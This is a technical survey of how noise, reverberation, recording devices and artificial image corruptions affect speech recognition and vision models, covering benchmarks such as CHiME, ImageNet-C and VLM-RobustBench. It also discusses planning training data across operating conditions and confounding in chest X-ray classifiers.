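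Artificial mixtures of sounds can be very realistic because sound waves add together. Adding a recording of traffic to a recording of speech gives nearly what a microphone would have captured with both present, unless the sum is loud enough to clip. The main difference is that people raise their voices and change their pronunciation in noise. A developer who pastes a van into a photograph also has to match its position, lighting and shadows to the scene.

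### Noise and reverberation in recent tests

For *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber, then simulated the voices in 14 furnished rooms with one or two noise sources. The 15 leading speech recognisers in their comparison had a mean word error rate of 4.4% on the original recordings. In the simulated rooms, the rate was 10.1% at signal-to-noise ratios of at least 14 dB, 20.5% at 8 to 12 dB and 41.3% at −2 to 6 dB. Having the speaker walk around added another 1 to 3 percentage points.

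On the original recordings, all 15 systems scored between 3.8% and 5.4%. In the strongest noise, they scored between 28.4% and 57.0%, so a buyer choosing a system for a noisy room would have learned little from the scores on clean speech.

Most of the study's researchers work for Treble Technologies, which sells acoustic simulation software, so they have an interest in showing that simulation is accurate. They tested this in a real office, where the mean error was 29.0% with measured echoes and 27.7% with simulated ones. The results are close, but they cover only one room with three kinds of wall treatment.

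Other tests measure noise and reverberation separately. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that steady noise at 10 dB had little effect on overall error rates, but strong reverberation raised them for some models. *REMORA* (2026), a voice-operated memory assistant, had an error rate of 10.03% with mild reverberation and 9.29% with noise at 10 dB. Reverberation affects larger models less. In *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (2026), it added 15.5 percentage points to the error rate of the smallest version of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser but only 2.3 points for the largest.

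Background voices are harder to handle than steady noise because they resemble the speech the system has to transcribe. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested live dictation systems with a distant microphone and several people talking in the background. Error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, and most errors were missing words. Google's Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips, which affected its overall score more than incorrect words did. Its error rate on the other 33 clips was 40.3%.

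Noise can also change which system is more accurate. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared Gemini, which processes the sound directly, with a system that transcribes it with Whisper and passes the text to a language model. Both judged whether a spoken sentence was positive or negative. Gemini was 2.0 percentage points more accurate on clean speech but 5.6 points less accurate when background voices were as loud as the speaker.

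*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tests older models under a wider range of conditions. Its 114 test scenarios include noise, echoes, accents, filters and recordings of real meetings. Whisper large-v2 was the most robust English model on average, although it ranked tenth on a public leaderboard at the time. Nvidia's Canary, which led that leaderboard, came fifth in robustness. It was much more sensitive than Whisper to echoes and to changes in speed and pitch.

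Shah and colleagues suggest that Whisper's training data included speech from many acoustic environments, since its developers did little to alter the recordings artificially. This resembles the finding that image classifiers trained on large, varied collections tolerate bad exposure. Across all the models in Shah and colleagues' study, however, robustness was more closely related to model size than to hours of training speech.

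### Dinner parties and meetings

The CHiME challenges, public competitions that began in 2011, show how far speech recognition in real rooms has progressed. The first four used single speakers and largely artificial mixtures of speech and noise. CHiME-5 and CHiME-6 used recordings of real dinner parties, where four people talk, eat and walk between rooms, and microphones around the home pick up all of them at once.

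In *Speech Robust Bench*, moving from microphones worn by the speakers to one in the room raised Whisper large-v2's error rate by about 27 percentage points on CHiME-6 and 13 points on office meetings. These recordings combine distance, reverberation, noise and overlapping speech, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the increase.

Teams in the CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 challenges had to build one system that works for dinner parties, interviews and, in CHiME-8, office meetings, with different microphones in each. Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 32 submitted systems in *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*. Even the best system had an error rate above 30% on the CHiME-6 dinner parties, though this rate also counts correct words as errors if they are assigned to the wrong person or time.

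Much of the remaining difficulty is working out who spoke when. When teams received the correct times for each speaker, errors on CHiME-6 fell noticeably. One team had tuned its system so closely to the dinner party recordings that it counted too many people in two-person interviews, and its error rate there rose.

A high error rate doesn't always spoil the final product. Cornell and colleagues also had a language model summarise the office meetings. Transcripts with error rates above 50% sometimes led to summaries roughly as good as those based on the best systems' transcripts, which had error rates of about 11%. A summary can still be useful when the transcript has many small errors, but a single error in a doctor's note is serious if it changes the dose.

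### Devices seen and unseen in training

The DCASE competition tests a different task, in which a system identifies which of ten scenes, such as a park, a tram or an airport, a recording comes from. Organisers recorded each place with several devices at the same time, so differences between the recordings come from the equipment and how people carried it. In the 2018 edition, according to *CAA-Net* (2020), the recordist wore one device in the ears, held a phone and carried another phone in a sleeve on a backpack strap. The main recorder supplied 864 clips per scene, and each phone supplied only 72.

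Later editions added simulated devices by convolving the main recordings with the measured response of other equipment, which changes h in the equation but not x. *Low-complexity acoustic scene classification for multi-device audio* (2021) reports that every system in that year's edition was more accurate on devices from its training data than on new ones. The gap was almost 3 percentage points for the winner and nearly 10 for a lower-ranked team. Accuracy fell less in unfamiliar cities. Most of the loss on new devices came from a GoPro action camera, whose sound differed more from the training data than the sound of the real and simulated phones and tablets. A test with only phones and tablets would have made the systems seem better at handling new equipment than they were.

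The 2025 DCASE challenge allowed systems to use the recording device's identity. According to *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (2025), organisers labelled each test recording with its device if that device was in the training data, and as "unknown" otherwise. A developer can then tune a separate version of the model for each known device and use a general one for the rest.

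The best device can also depend on who is speaking. *MUSCAT* (2026) recorded the same conversations with smart glasses and other equipment. Whisper's results for the person wearing the glasses were up to 29% better with the glasses than with a device called OWL, but its results for the other person were worse with the glasses.

### Training with noise, echoes and masks

To prepare a recogniser for noise, developers mix recorded noise into clean training speech. They multiply the noise by

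g = √( speech power / (noise power × 10^(R/10)) )

where R is the desired signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. If the two recordings have equal power and R is 10, g is about 0.32. Developers vary R and the type of noise so that the model doesn't learn to ignore only one fan or one street.

*ASR Under Noise* (2025) tested noise-aware training on Javanese and Sundanese, two languages of Indonesia, using types of noise that were absent from the training data. It reduced Whisper large-v3's error rate in noise from 79.91% to 41.37%. The gain may be smaller in English, where the model already performs well.

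To simulate reverberation, developers convolve clean speech with a room impulse response, the pattern of echoes that follows a very short click. They can measure it in a real room or calculate it from the room's shape and materials. Simple simulations treat sound as rays that bounce off flat walls. Better ones also model how low-frequency sound bends around furniture. Saini and colleagues cite work in which training data from a simulator of this better kind cut errors in real rooms by up to 38% compared with the simpler method.

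A third method, SpecAugment, alters the spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is in each short slice of time. During training, it blanks out random bands of frequencies and short stretches of time. The model has to identify words from the remaining sound and the context, as it would if a door slam covered a syllable. *ASR Under Noise* found that SpecAugment also improved recognition in noise, even though it adds no noise.

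However, relying on context can cause errors. Tay and colleagues note that when a sentence breaks off, recognisers may complete it with words nobody said. A voice assistant that turns "delete" into "delete all" could delete more than the user intended.

### Several microphones

When two microphones are 10 centimetres apart, speech from one side reaches one of them up to 0.29 milliseconds before the other. Software can shift one recording by that delay and add the two. The speech then lines up and doubles in amplitude, which quadruples its power. Noise that is unrelated between the microphones only doubles in power, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by 3 dB. With four microphones, it improves by 6 dB. The gain is smaller if the microphones pick up the same noise, such as a nearby television.

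All teams in CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 used a more advanced method called guided source separation. It first estimates when each person speaks, then uses those times to estimate how each voice reaches the different microphones and to filter out the other voices. Errors in the first step carry over, because the system creates no filter for a person it fails to count. Most teams also discarded the worst microphones for each stretch of speech, since a microphone beside a noisy appliance can make the result worse.

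### When noise reduction makes recognition worse

Software that reduces noise in a single recording can make speech more pleasant for people but harder for a recogniser to transcribe. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, tested this with 500 mock medical consultations. They ran four recognisers on the original recordings and on versions with nine kinds and levels of added noise, each with and without enhancement by a program called MetricGAN+. Enhancement increased the error rate in all 40 comparisons, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points.

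With hospital noise at 10 dB, Whisper's error rate rose from 8.82% to 25.83% after the audio was enhanced, and Gemini Flash 2.0's rose from 7.34% to 12.32%. The largest increase was 46.6 points, for Gemini in strong artificial hiss.

MetricGAN+ multiplies each cell of the spectrogram by a factor meant to suppress noise. If a cell contains mostly noise and a little of a quiet "f", the program weakens both. Its developers trained it to raise scores for perceived quality, which may not fall much when a faint consonant disappears. The recognisers had been trained on large amounts of noisy speech but probably little enhanced speech, so the cleaned recordings may have resembled their training data less than the noisy ones did.

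Chondhekar and colleagues did not test which explanation matters more. Retraining a recogniser on enhanced speech would help to show which, because it would remove the unfamiliarity but not restore the lost consonants. The CHiME results suggest that unfamiliarity plays a part, since Cornell and colleagues found it crucial to include separated speech in their recognisers' training data. Guided source separation also has an advantage over MetricGAN+, because it uses additional microphones that supply new information about the speech.

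Sound-quality scores are a poor guide to whether enhancement will help speech recognition. In *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse* (2026), the enhancement program MetricGAN+ raised a standard score for perceived quality from 1.76 to 1.94, but the error rate of the recogniser Whisper rose from 53.1% to 64.7%. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) found in *Too Good to Be True* that error rates can also be a poor measure of how well an enhancement program cleaned the sound, because modern recognisers can be very robust to noise and good at guessing from context.

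Chondhekar and colleagues point out that computers often apply noise suppression or echo cancellation before an application receives the sound, so developers may be using this software without having chosen it. A developer who trains on unprocessed recordings should therefore check what the operating system does to the microphone signal and compare error rates with that processing on and off.

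## Benchmarks of artificially degraded images

To test how a vision model handles degraded images, researchers take an already labelled test set, use a program to add blur, noise or fog to every picture, and compare the model's answers before and after. They call such an edit a corruption. The scene stays the same, so differences in traffic or camera position can't distort the comparison as they can with recordings of real weather.

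### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which later benchmarks often copy. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation pictures:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise (scattered pixels with wrong values)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
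- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes in five levels of severity, which makes 75 degraded versions of every picture. To score a model, researchers first measure its error rate, the share of pictures it labels wrongly, at each level. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

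corruption error = sum of the model's five error rates / sum of AlexNet's five error rates

Suppose a model gets 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the pictures wrong as fog thickens, and the baseline gets 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% wrong. The sums are 250 and 395, so the corruption error for fog is 250 / 395, or about 63%. This means the model makes about 63% as many errors as the baseline. Its average error rate is 50%.

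The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 types. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, with errors ranging from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass.

A model can achieve a low mean corruption error just because it makes few errors on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative error, which subtracts the error on clean pictures from every term. If the model in the example gets 20% of clean pictures wrong and the baseline 45%, the sums become 250 − 5 × 20 = 150 and 395 − 5 × 45 = 170. The relative error is 88%, so much of the model's advantage came from its better accuracy on clean pictures. ResNet-50's relative error, averaged over all corruption types, was 105.0%. It lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did, although it was far better on clean pictures. Some larger networks improved on both measures, such as ResNeXt-101, with a mean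 corruption error of 62.2% and a relative error of 80.1%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because the score would then overestimate how well a model copes with new ones. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for others. They provide four further corruptions for checking progress during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation.

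The mean corruption error weights every corruption type and severity equally. Rain and darkness affect a car camera far more often than elastic distortion does, so a car maker can't use the score to estimate how many more errors to expect on the road.

### Vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied the method to models that answer questions about a picture. It used 49 kinds of alteration. Of these, 42 come in three strengths and seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off, which gives 133 settings. The 11 models have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them, and belong to four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. The main averages leave out two models that reason at length before they answer.

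The questions came from two existing collections. The 869 from MMBench depend heavily on what the picture shows, while the 532 from MMMU-Pro require expert knowledge of subjects from science to the humanities. All are multiple-choice, so a model can get some of them right without the picture, from the wording or from general knowledge. To allow for this, Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures and calculated

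visual gain = accuracy with the clean picture − accuracy without a picture

relative corruption error = accuracy lost through the alteration / visual gain

Molmo2-8B, for example, answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures and 40.0% without any pictures, a visual gain of 48.4 points. The most damaging alteration lowered its score by 33.9 points, or 70% of that gain. The average visual gain was only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 46.7 on MMBench, so a small drop on MMMU-Pro can mean that even clean pictures added little to the score. Strong elastic distortion lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's MMMU-Pro score by just 7.4 points, but its visual gain was 7.1, so it did no better with the distorted pictures than with none.

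Strong darkening, which multiplies every pixel value by 0.1, lowered accuracy on MMBench by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur lowered it by 8.1 points. An appendix gives a loss of 4.0 points from strong darkening for the three Qwen models, but that figure is probably a mistake, because only 3.1% of their answers changed from right to wrong. Even a 4.0-point loss would be smaller than the loss those models had from mild glass blur.

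The largest drops came from enlarging the picture sixfold, a form of resampling, and from elastic distortion, which pulls parts of the picture in different directions. The table shows the average loss on MMBench in percentage points.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold enlargement | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
| Strong elastic distortion | 25.3 | 26.3 | 24.7 | 23.4 |
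| Strong zoom blur | 10.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 13.2 |
| Mild glass blur | 7.0 | 9.8 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| Strong shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Strong pixelation | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |

The families differ little in the first two rows, but they differ by a factor of two or more for shot noise, the kind cameras record in dim light. A developer choosing a model for a dark warehouse would learn more from the shot noise row than from an overall average.

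Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models tolerate changes in brightness and compression but not changes in spatial structure. Most of these models cut a picture into small squares and process each square as a unit. Saxena and colleagues suggest that moving pixels within and between the squares produces patterns the models have not learned, but they did not test this explanation.

Some of the drops may have other causes. Enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, so the models may have trouble with the larger size itself, or the program that enlarged the pictures may have changed something else. Mirroring the pictures left to right lowered scores by 6.9 points, but it also changes the correct answer to a question about which object is on the left, and the scoring kept the old answer. Inverting the colours, which lowered scores by 10.1 points, creates the same problem for questions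 about colour.

Glass blur also did less harm at higher severities. For the Qwen models, the loss fell from 7.0 points at the mildest level to 4.1 at the strongest. The effect scrambles nearby pixels and smooths the result, and in the paper's list of settings only the smoothing increases with severity. More smoothing may hide some of the scrambling, which would explain the smaller loss. Developers using such a benchmark should therefore test every level, because a model that passes at the strongest may still fail at the mildest.

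### Lighting and materials in robot vision

Software can easily darken a whole picture by editing its pixels, but turning a steel cup into a glass one requires redrawing what is behind it. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is built around such cases and tests models that might guide robots. Its 7,183 examples cover difficult materials, viewpoints, lighting and arrangements of objects. Wu and colleagues selected 2,927 from existing collections, found or photographed 1,660 more, and made 2,596 with image-generating software, which they instructed to change one factor and leave the rest alone. People checked every generated picture.

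The best of 16 models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scored 58.1% overall. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%. The table shows results for lighting and materials.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture too dark | 55.3% | 41.8% | 44.3% |
| Part of the picture too dark | 59.2% | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| Whole picture too bright | 61.8% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| Part of the picture too bright | 71.0% | 65.9% | 54.1% |
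| Misleading reflections | 45.3% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Transparent objects | 60.7% | 39.1% | 45.7% |
| Dark, light-absorbing surfaces | 66.5% | 53.5% | 48.8% |

All three models in this table scored lowest on reflections. However, each row uses different scenes and questions, and Wu and colleagues give no scores for good conditions to compare with each row, so the reflective scenes may simply have had harder questions.

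The scoring is also strict. More than half of the examples ask the model to point to an object or draw a box around it, and a box counts only if it overlaps the true one by at least 95%. GPT-5.5 reached 50% overlap on 80.3% of its boxes but 95% overlap on only 15.0%. A robot arm reaching for a cup may not need the stricter standard.

For the generated pictures, Wu and colleagues compared answers to the same question before and after the edit. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 35.5% for the Qwen3-VL models and from 64.3% to 40.1% for the newer Qwen3.6 models. InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 hardly changed, but their accuracy was only 10.0% and 12.2% before the edit. These figures combine all four kinds of difficulty, so they don't show how much the lighting or the materials alone reduced accuracy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the software may also have introduced faults of its own.

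### Artificial and natural variation

Corruption benchmarks are useful to a car maker or a hospital only if models that do well on them also do well on images that vary naturally. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), using 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They found that in many cases robustness to artificial changes carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

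They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. A better classifier usually does better on every test set, so its scores on corrupted pictures and on new photographs will rise together even if neither has anything to do with the other. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve through the results of 78 standard models to predict a model's accuracy on new pictures from its accuracy on the standard test set. They then defined

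effective robustness = actual accuracy on the new pictures − predicted accuracy

If the curve predicts 68% and the model reaches 70%, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

Taori and colleagues studied models with special training or extra data, comparing their effective robustness on corrupted pictures with that on ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. The correlation was 0.24, so one measure accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted the results better than the average of all types, but training on them did not make models much more robust to new datasets.

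This is strong evidence against using an average corruption score as a general measure of robustness, but it is less informative about cameras and weather. The study's natural test sets contain newly collected photographs, objects in unusual positions, neighbouring video frames and pictures chosen because a classifier had failed on them. None isolates fog, darkness or a new lens, so performance on artificial blur could still be a good predictor of performance on real blur.

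In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) disputed the claim that artificial changes to images don't help models handle natural ones. They collected 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ResNet-50 mislabelled 63.9% of them. After training with two methods that distort images, it mislabelled 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%. Taori and colleagues accepted this in a later version of their paper and calculated an effective robustness of 11.2 points for the two methods combined.

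Hendrycks and colleagues gathered 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and report that results on artificial blur correlated with results on these real images. They found the photographs by searching for an object's name plus the word "blurry", so the set may overrepresent deliberate or striking blur.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested models on shop fronts from Google Street View, changing one factor at a time. The error rate roughly doubled when the shop fronts were in France instead of North America, and artificially altering the training images hardly helped. A different year or an older Street View camera had much less effect. They conclude that no method they tested improves robustness consistently, which puts them closer to Taori and colleagues than it appears from their dispute.

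*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models that label the pixels of street scenes. It compared their scores on artificially degraded Cityscapes images with their scores on ACDC's real images of night, fog, rain and snow. The average scores correlated, and the paper concludes that researchers don't need to record such conditions themselves.

That conclusion goes too far. The comparison uses raw scores, so the correlation may largely reflect that better models do better on both, an effect Taori and colleagues removed. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a loss. If three models score 80%, 70% and 60% on artificial fog and 40%, 30% and 20% on real fog, the correlation is perfect, but a developer who relied on the artificial scores would overestimate each model's score on real fog by 40 points.

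Results for single corruptions are another reason for caution. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), scores on artificial snow correlated strongly with scores on ACDC, but scores on artificial fog and brightness correlated only weakly. The brightness corruption in ImageNet-C makes pictures lighter, so it unsurprisingly predicts little about night driving, the hardest condition in ACDC. *DispBench* (2025) nevertheless calls it "a safe assumption" that the general finding for labelling pixels extends to matching points between images, but makes no new comparison.

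In the ImageNet-ES experiment, training with strong artificial changes improved accuracy on artificially degraded pictures but not on photographs taken with real camera settings, which supports the sceptics. Together, the studies suggest that a corruption benchmark can reveal a weakness and help rank models roughly, but they give no reason to trust it for estimating error rates in real fog or darkness.

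### Effects missing from edited photographs

An edited photograph starts from a recording made in good conditions, so it contains information that a camera in bad conditions would have lost. For example, the strong darkening in *VLM-RobustBench* reduces pixel values to a tenth, which on the typical tone curve given earlier corresponds to 0.1^2.2, or about 0.6%, of the light. If the scene were really that dark, a pixel that had collected 10,000 electrons would collect 63, and with a read noise of 3 electrons its signal-to-noise ratio would fall from 100 to about 7. The program instead scales down the signal and noise together, so the ratio stays the same apart from rounding. This may be why darkening reduced the models' accuracy so little, whereas classifiers in SNAP, where the camera did record less light, lost more accuracy on dark pictures than on bright ones.

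Darkening an image artificially does not restore detail lost in its bright areas. If the sky in the original is clipped to plain white, darkening turns it plain grey, whereas a camera with a shorter exposure would have recorded the clouds.

ImageNet-C's simulated fog has a similar problem. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, but ImageNet-C overlays a random cloud texture on the image without accounting for distance. A pedestrian 5 metres away can end up as faint as one 50 metres away.

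Corruption benchmarks also usually apply one change at a time, while real conditions change together. At night, low light, longer exposures, headlamp flare and coloured street lamps all affect a car camera's images at once. Two changes that are harmless separately can be serious in combination. Suppose a thin lamp post stands out from the noise by a factor of 20, and a detector needs a factor of 3 to find it. Blur that spreads the post over five pixels reduces the factor to 4, and quadrupling the noise reduces it to 5, so the detector still finds the post in either case. Both changes together reduce the factor to 1, and the detector misses the post. Because conditions occur together, Wu and colleagues allowed several labels per picture, but they note that the causes are still hard to separate.

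Finally, a real camera adjusts to the scene. In low light, automatic exposure lengthens the shutter time and raises the ISO, and the image signal processor smooths the noise. The resulting picture may be as bright as one taken in daytime but blurred, grainy and short of texture, whereas a digitally darkened photograph is dim but mostly keeps its original sharpness and texture. ImageNet-C also adds noise to finished pictures, with each pixel's error independent of its neighbours'. In a camera, the noise is present before demosaicing, noise reduction and sharpening, which can turn it into coloured blotches several pixels wide. A model that performs well on images with fine, even grain may still make errors when these blotches resemble the texture of a coat or a road.

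## Choosing and generating training data

Training on real photographs taken with many camera settings made ResNet-50 more accurate on such photographs, and training on night images made DeepLabv3+ more accurate at night. Developers therefore need training images from the conditions in which their system will work. Engineers call the stated list of these conditions the operational design domain. A developer can turn this list into a collection plan by dividing it into cells and counting the images in each.

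### A table of 60 cells

Suppose a car maker plans for four light levels, five types of weather and three camera models, which makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 cells. Its test cars record 100,000 images in proportion to normal use. Of all driving, 70% is in daylight, 10% at twilight, 15% on lit streets at night and 5% on unlit roads. The weather is dry 80% of the time, with light rain for 14%, heavy rain for 3%, snow for 2% and fog for 1%. Camera A is on 70% of the cars, B on 20% and C on 10%. If these factors are independent, the images are distributed across the cells as follows.

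| Light | Camera | Dry | Light rain | Heavy rain | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | A | 39,200 | 6,860 | 1,470 | 980 | 490 |
| Daylight | B | 11,200 | 1,960 | 420 | 280 | 140 |
| Daylight | C | 5,600 | 980 | 210 | 140 | 70 |
| Twilight | A | 5,600 | 980 | 210 | 140 | 70 |
| Twilight | B | 1,600 | 280 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Twilight | C | 800 | 140 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Night, lit | A | 8,400 | 1,470 | 315 | 210 | 105 |
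| Night, lit | B | 2,400 | 420 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Night, lit | C | 1,200 | 210 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Night, unlit | A | 2,800 | 490 | 105 | 70 | 35 |
| Night, unlit | B | 800 | 140 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Night, unlit | C | 400 | 70 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The expected number of images in the rarest cell, fog on an unlit road with camera C, is five, but the cell will probably get none. If each drive contributes 100 images under one set of conditions, there are only 1,000 drives, and the chance that none of them falls into this cell is 95%. In 23 of the 60 cells, the expected number of images is below 100, or less than one drive. Recording ten times as much would help, but 720,000 of the 900,000 extra images would show dry weather.

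Real conditions depend on one another, so a developer should also use weather records and remove combinations that cannot occur. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Clear Skies*, did this for a set of 55,187 computer-rendered images for detecting drones. Snow appears only in winter and falling leaves only in autumn. Every other combination of season and weather has between 2,000 and 6,000 images, except clear weather in spring and summer, which has 200 because an older dataset already covered it.

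The table also needs a clear definition of each condition. Lenhard and colleagues point out that two collections of real drone images are described as including rain or snow but mainly show overcast skies and snow on the ground, with little visible precipitation. Developers should also count how many images of each condition have the labels they need. According to Sakaridis and colleagues, night scenes make up 40% of the object detection images in BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, but only 3% of the images with a label for every pixel.

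### Filling the rare cells

Oversampling is the easiest remedy. The developer shows the model each rare image several times as often as an ordinary one. This gives the rare condition more weight but adds no new scenes, so it cannot help with a combination of camera and conditions that has no images. If camera C has 70 images of daytime fog from a single drive, showing each one 20 times gives the model 1,400 examples of the same few streets and pedestrians, which it may memorise.

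Developers can find new scenes by searching recordings from cars already on the road. A small model tags the weather in each image, and people check the results. Suppose 1% of a million images show fog, and the tagging model finds 90% of these but also flags 2% of the others. People then check 28,800 images, of which 9,000 show fog, instead of a million. However, the tagging model is best at finding fog that resembles its own training images, so it may miss the unusual fog that the developer most needs. Searching also can't provide images from a camera that no car carries yet.

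*Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection* (2026) describes a dataset for training such tagging models. Three people labelled each of its 503,875 images for 12 attributes, including the type and intensity of the weather. The images come from only 227 videos, an average of about 2,200 per video, so many probably look alike. Road spray and water or snow on the windscreen are rare even in this dataset.

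In targeted collection, a crew drives out when the forecast is right, so developers can record any combination of conditions that the weather allows. For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues recorded several days of video and kept only the parts with intense fog, rain, snow or darkness. They chose images at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart to avoid near-duplicates. Each recording had only one of the four conditions, so their effects are easier to separate, but the dataset has no rain or fog at night.

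A crew can't control the traffic, however. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) notes that fewer vehicles and pedestrians are out in fog, so each image contains fewer objects to learn from. A car maker would therefore do well to search its fleet's recordings first, then send crews out for the cells that are still short. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that common image collections consist mostly of well-lit scenes, so photographs from the web are unlikely to fill those cells.

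### Confounding

Suppose all the snow images come from camera C, and camera C recorded nothing else. A detector finds 90% of pedestrians in dry weather with cameras A and B but only 70% in snow with camera C. The loss of 20 percentage points could come from the snow, the camera or both, and no analysis of these images can separate the two effects. Statisticians call this confounding. It also affects training, because the model may learn to recognise people in snow only with camera C's colours and sharpness, and then miss them in snow with camera A. Recording dry streets with camera C would show how much of the loss comes from the camera. The developer also needs snow images from cameras A and B to learn whether snow affects them as much as it affects camera C.

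Confounding does more damage when the instrument is linked to the correct answer, because the model can then use the instrument as a shortcut. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, but in 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana.

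A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, which were not in its training data. Its AUC was also lower when each training hospital was tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The combined score was higher because the model could also improve it by distinguishing between the two hospitals.

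That shortcut is very effective because Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied about 80% of those without. Consider every possible pair of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without. A program that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image ranks about 73% of these pairs correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital and count as half right, which brings the AUC to about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

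They also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. The network detected the metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right. Cropping out the markers would not have hidden the hospital's identity, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

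Even one hospital can have this problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted brightness. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so the type of machine was correlated with the diagnosis.

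To test whether models exploit differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals, researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on images from Indiana |
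|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference in rates grew, the model scored higher on a test set with the same imbalance, but that score became less predictive of its performance in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

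The natural data do not isolate the scanner's effect, because the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how readily they recorded a possible pneumonia. Combining hospitals still improved the score in Indiana, where the model trained on both scored 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for models trained on one. However, it would be wrong to report 0.931 as the expected performance elsewhere.

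In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that the camera also affects general-purpose models. They tested 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a recent smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, they used each encoder to search by similarity for the other photograph of the same subject. Some encoders found almost every match when the wrong candidates came from the other type of camera, but a nearly perfect encoder's success rate could fall below 85% when the wrong candidates came from the same type as the given photograph.

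Encoders trained to match images with captions were the most sensitive. In another test, Ramos and colleagues blanked out 95% of each picture so that its subject was barely recognisable. A simple classifier using these encoders' output still identified the correct camera maker, out of nine, more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A model built on such an encoder may therefore also be sensitive to the camera.

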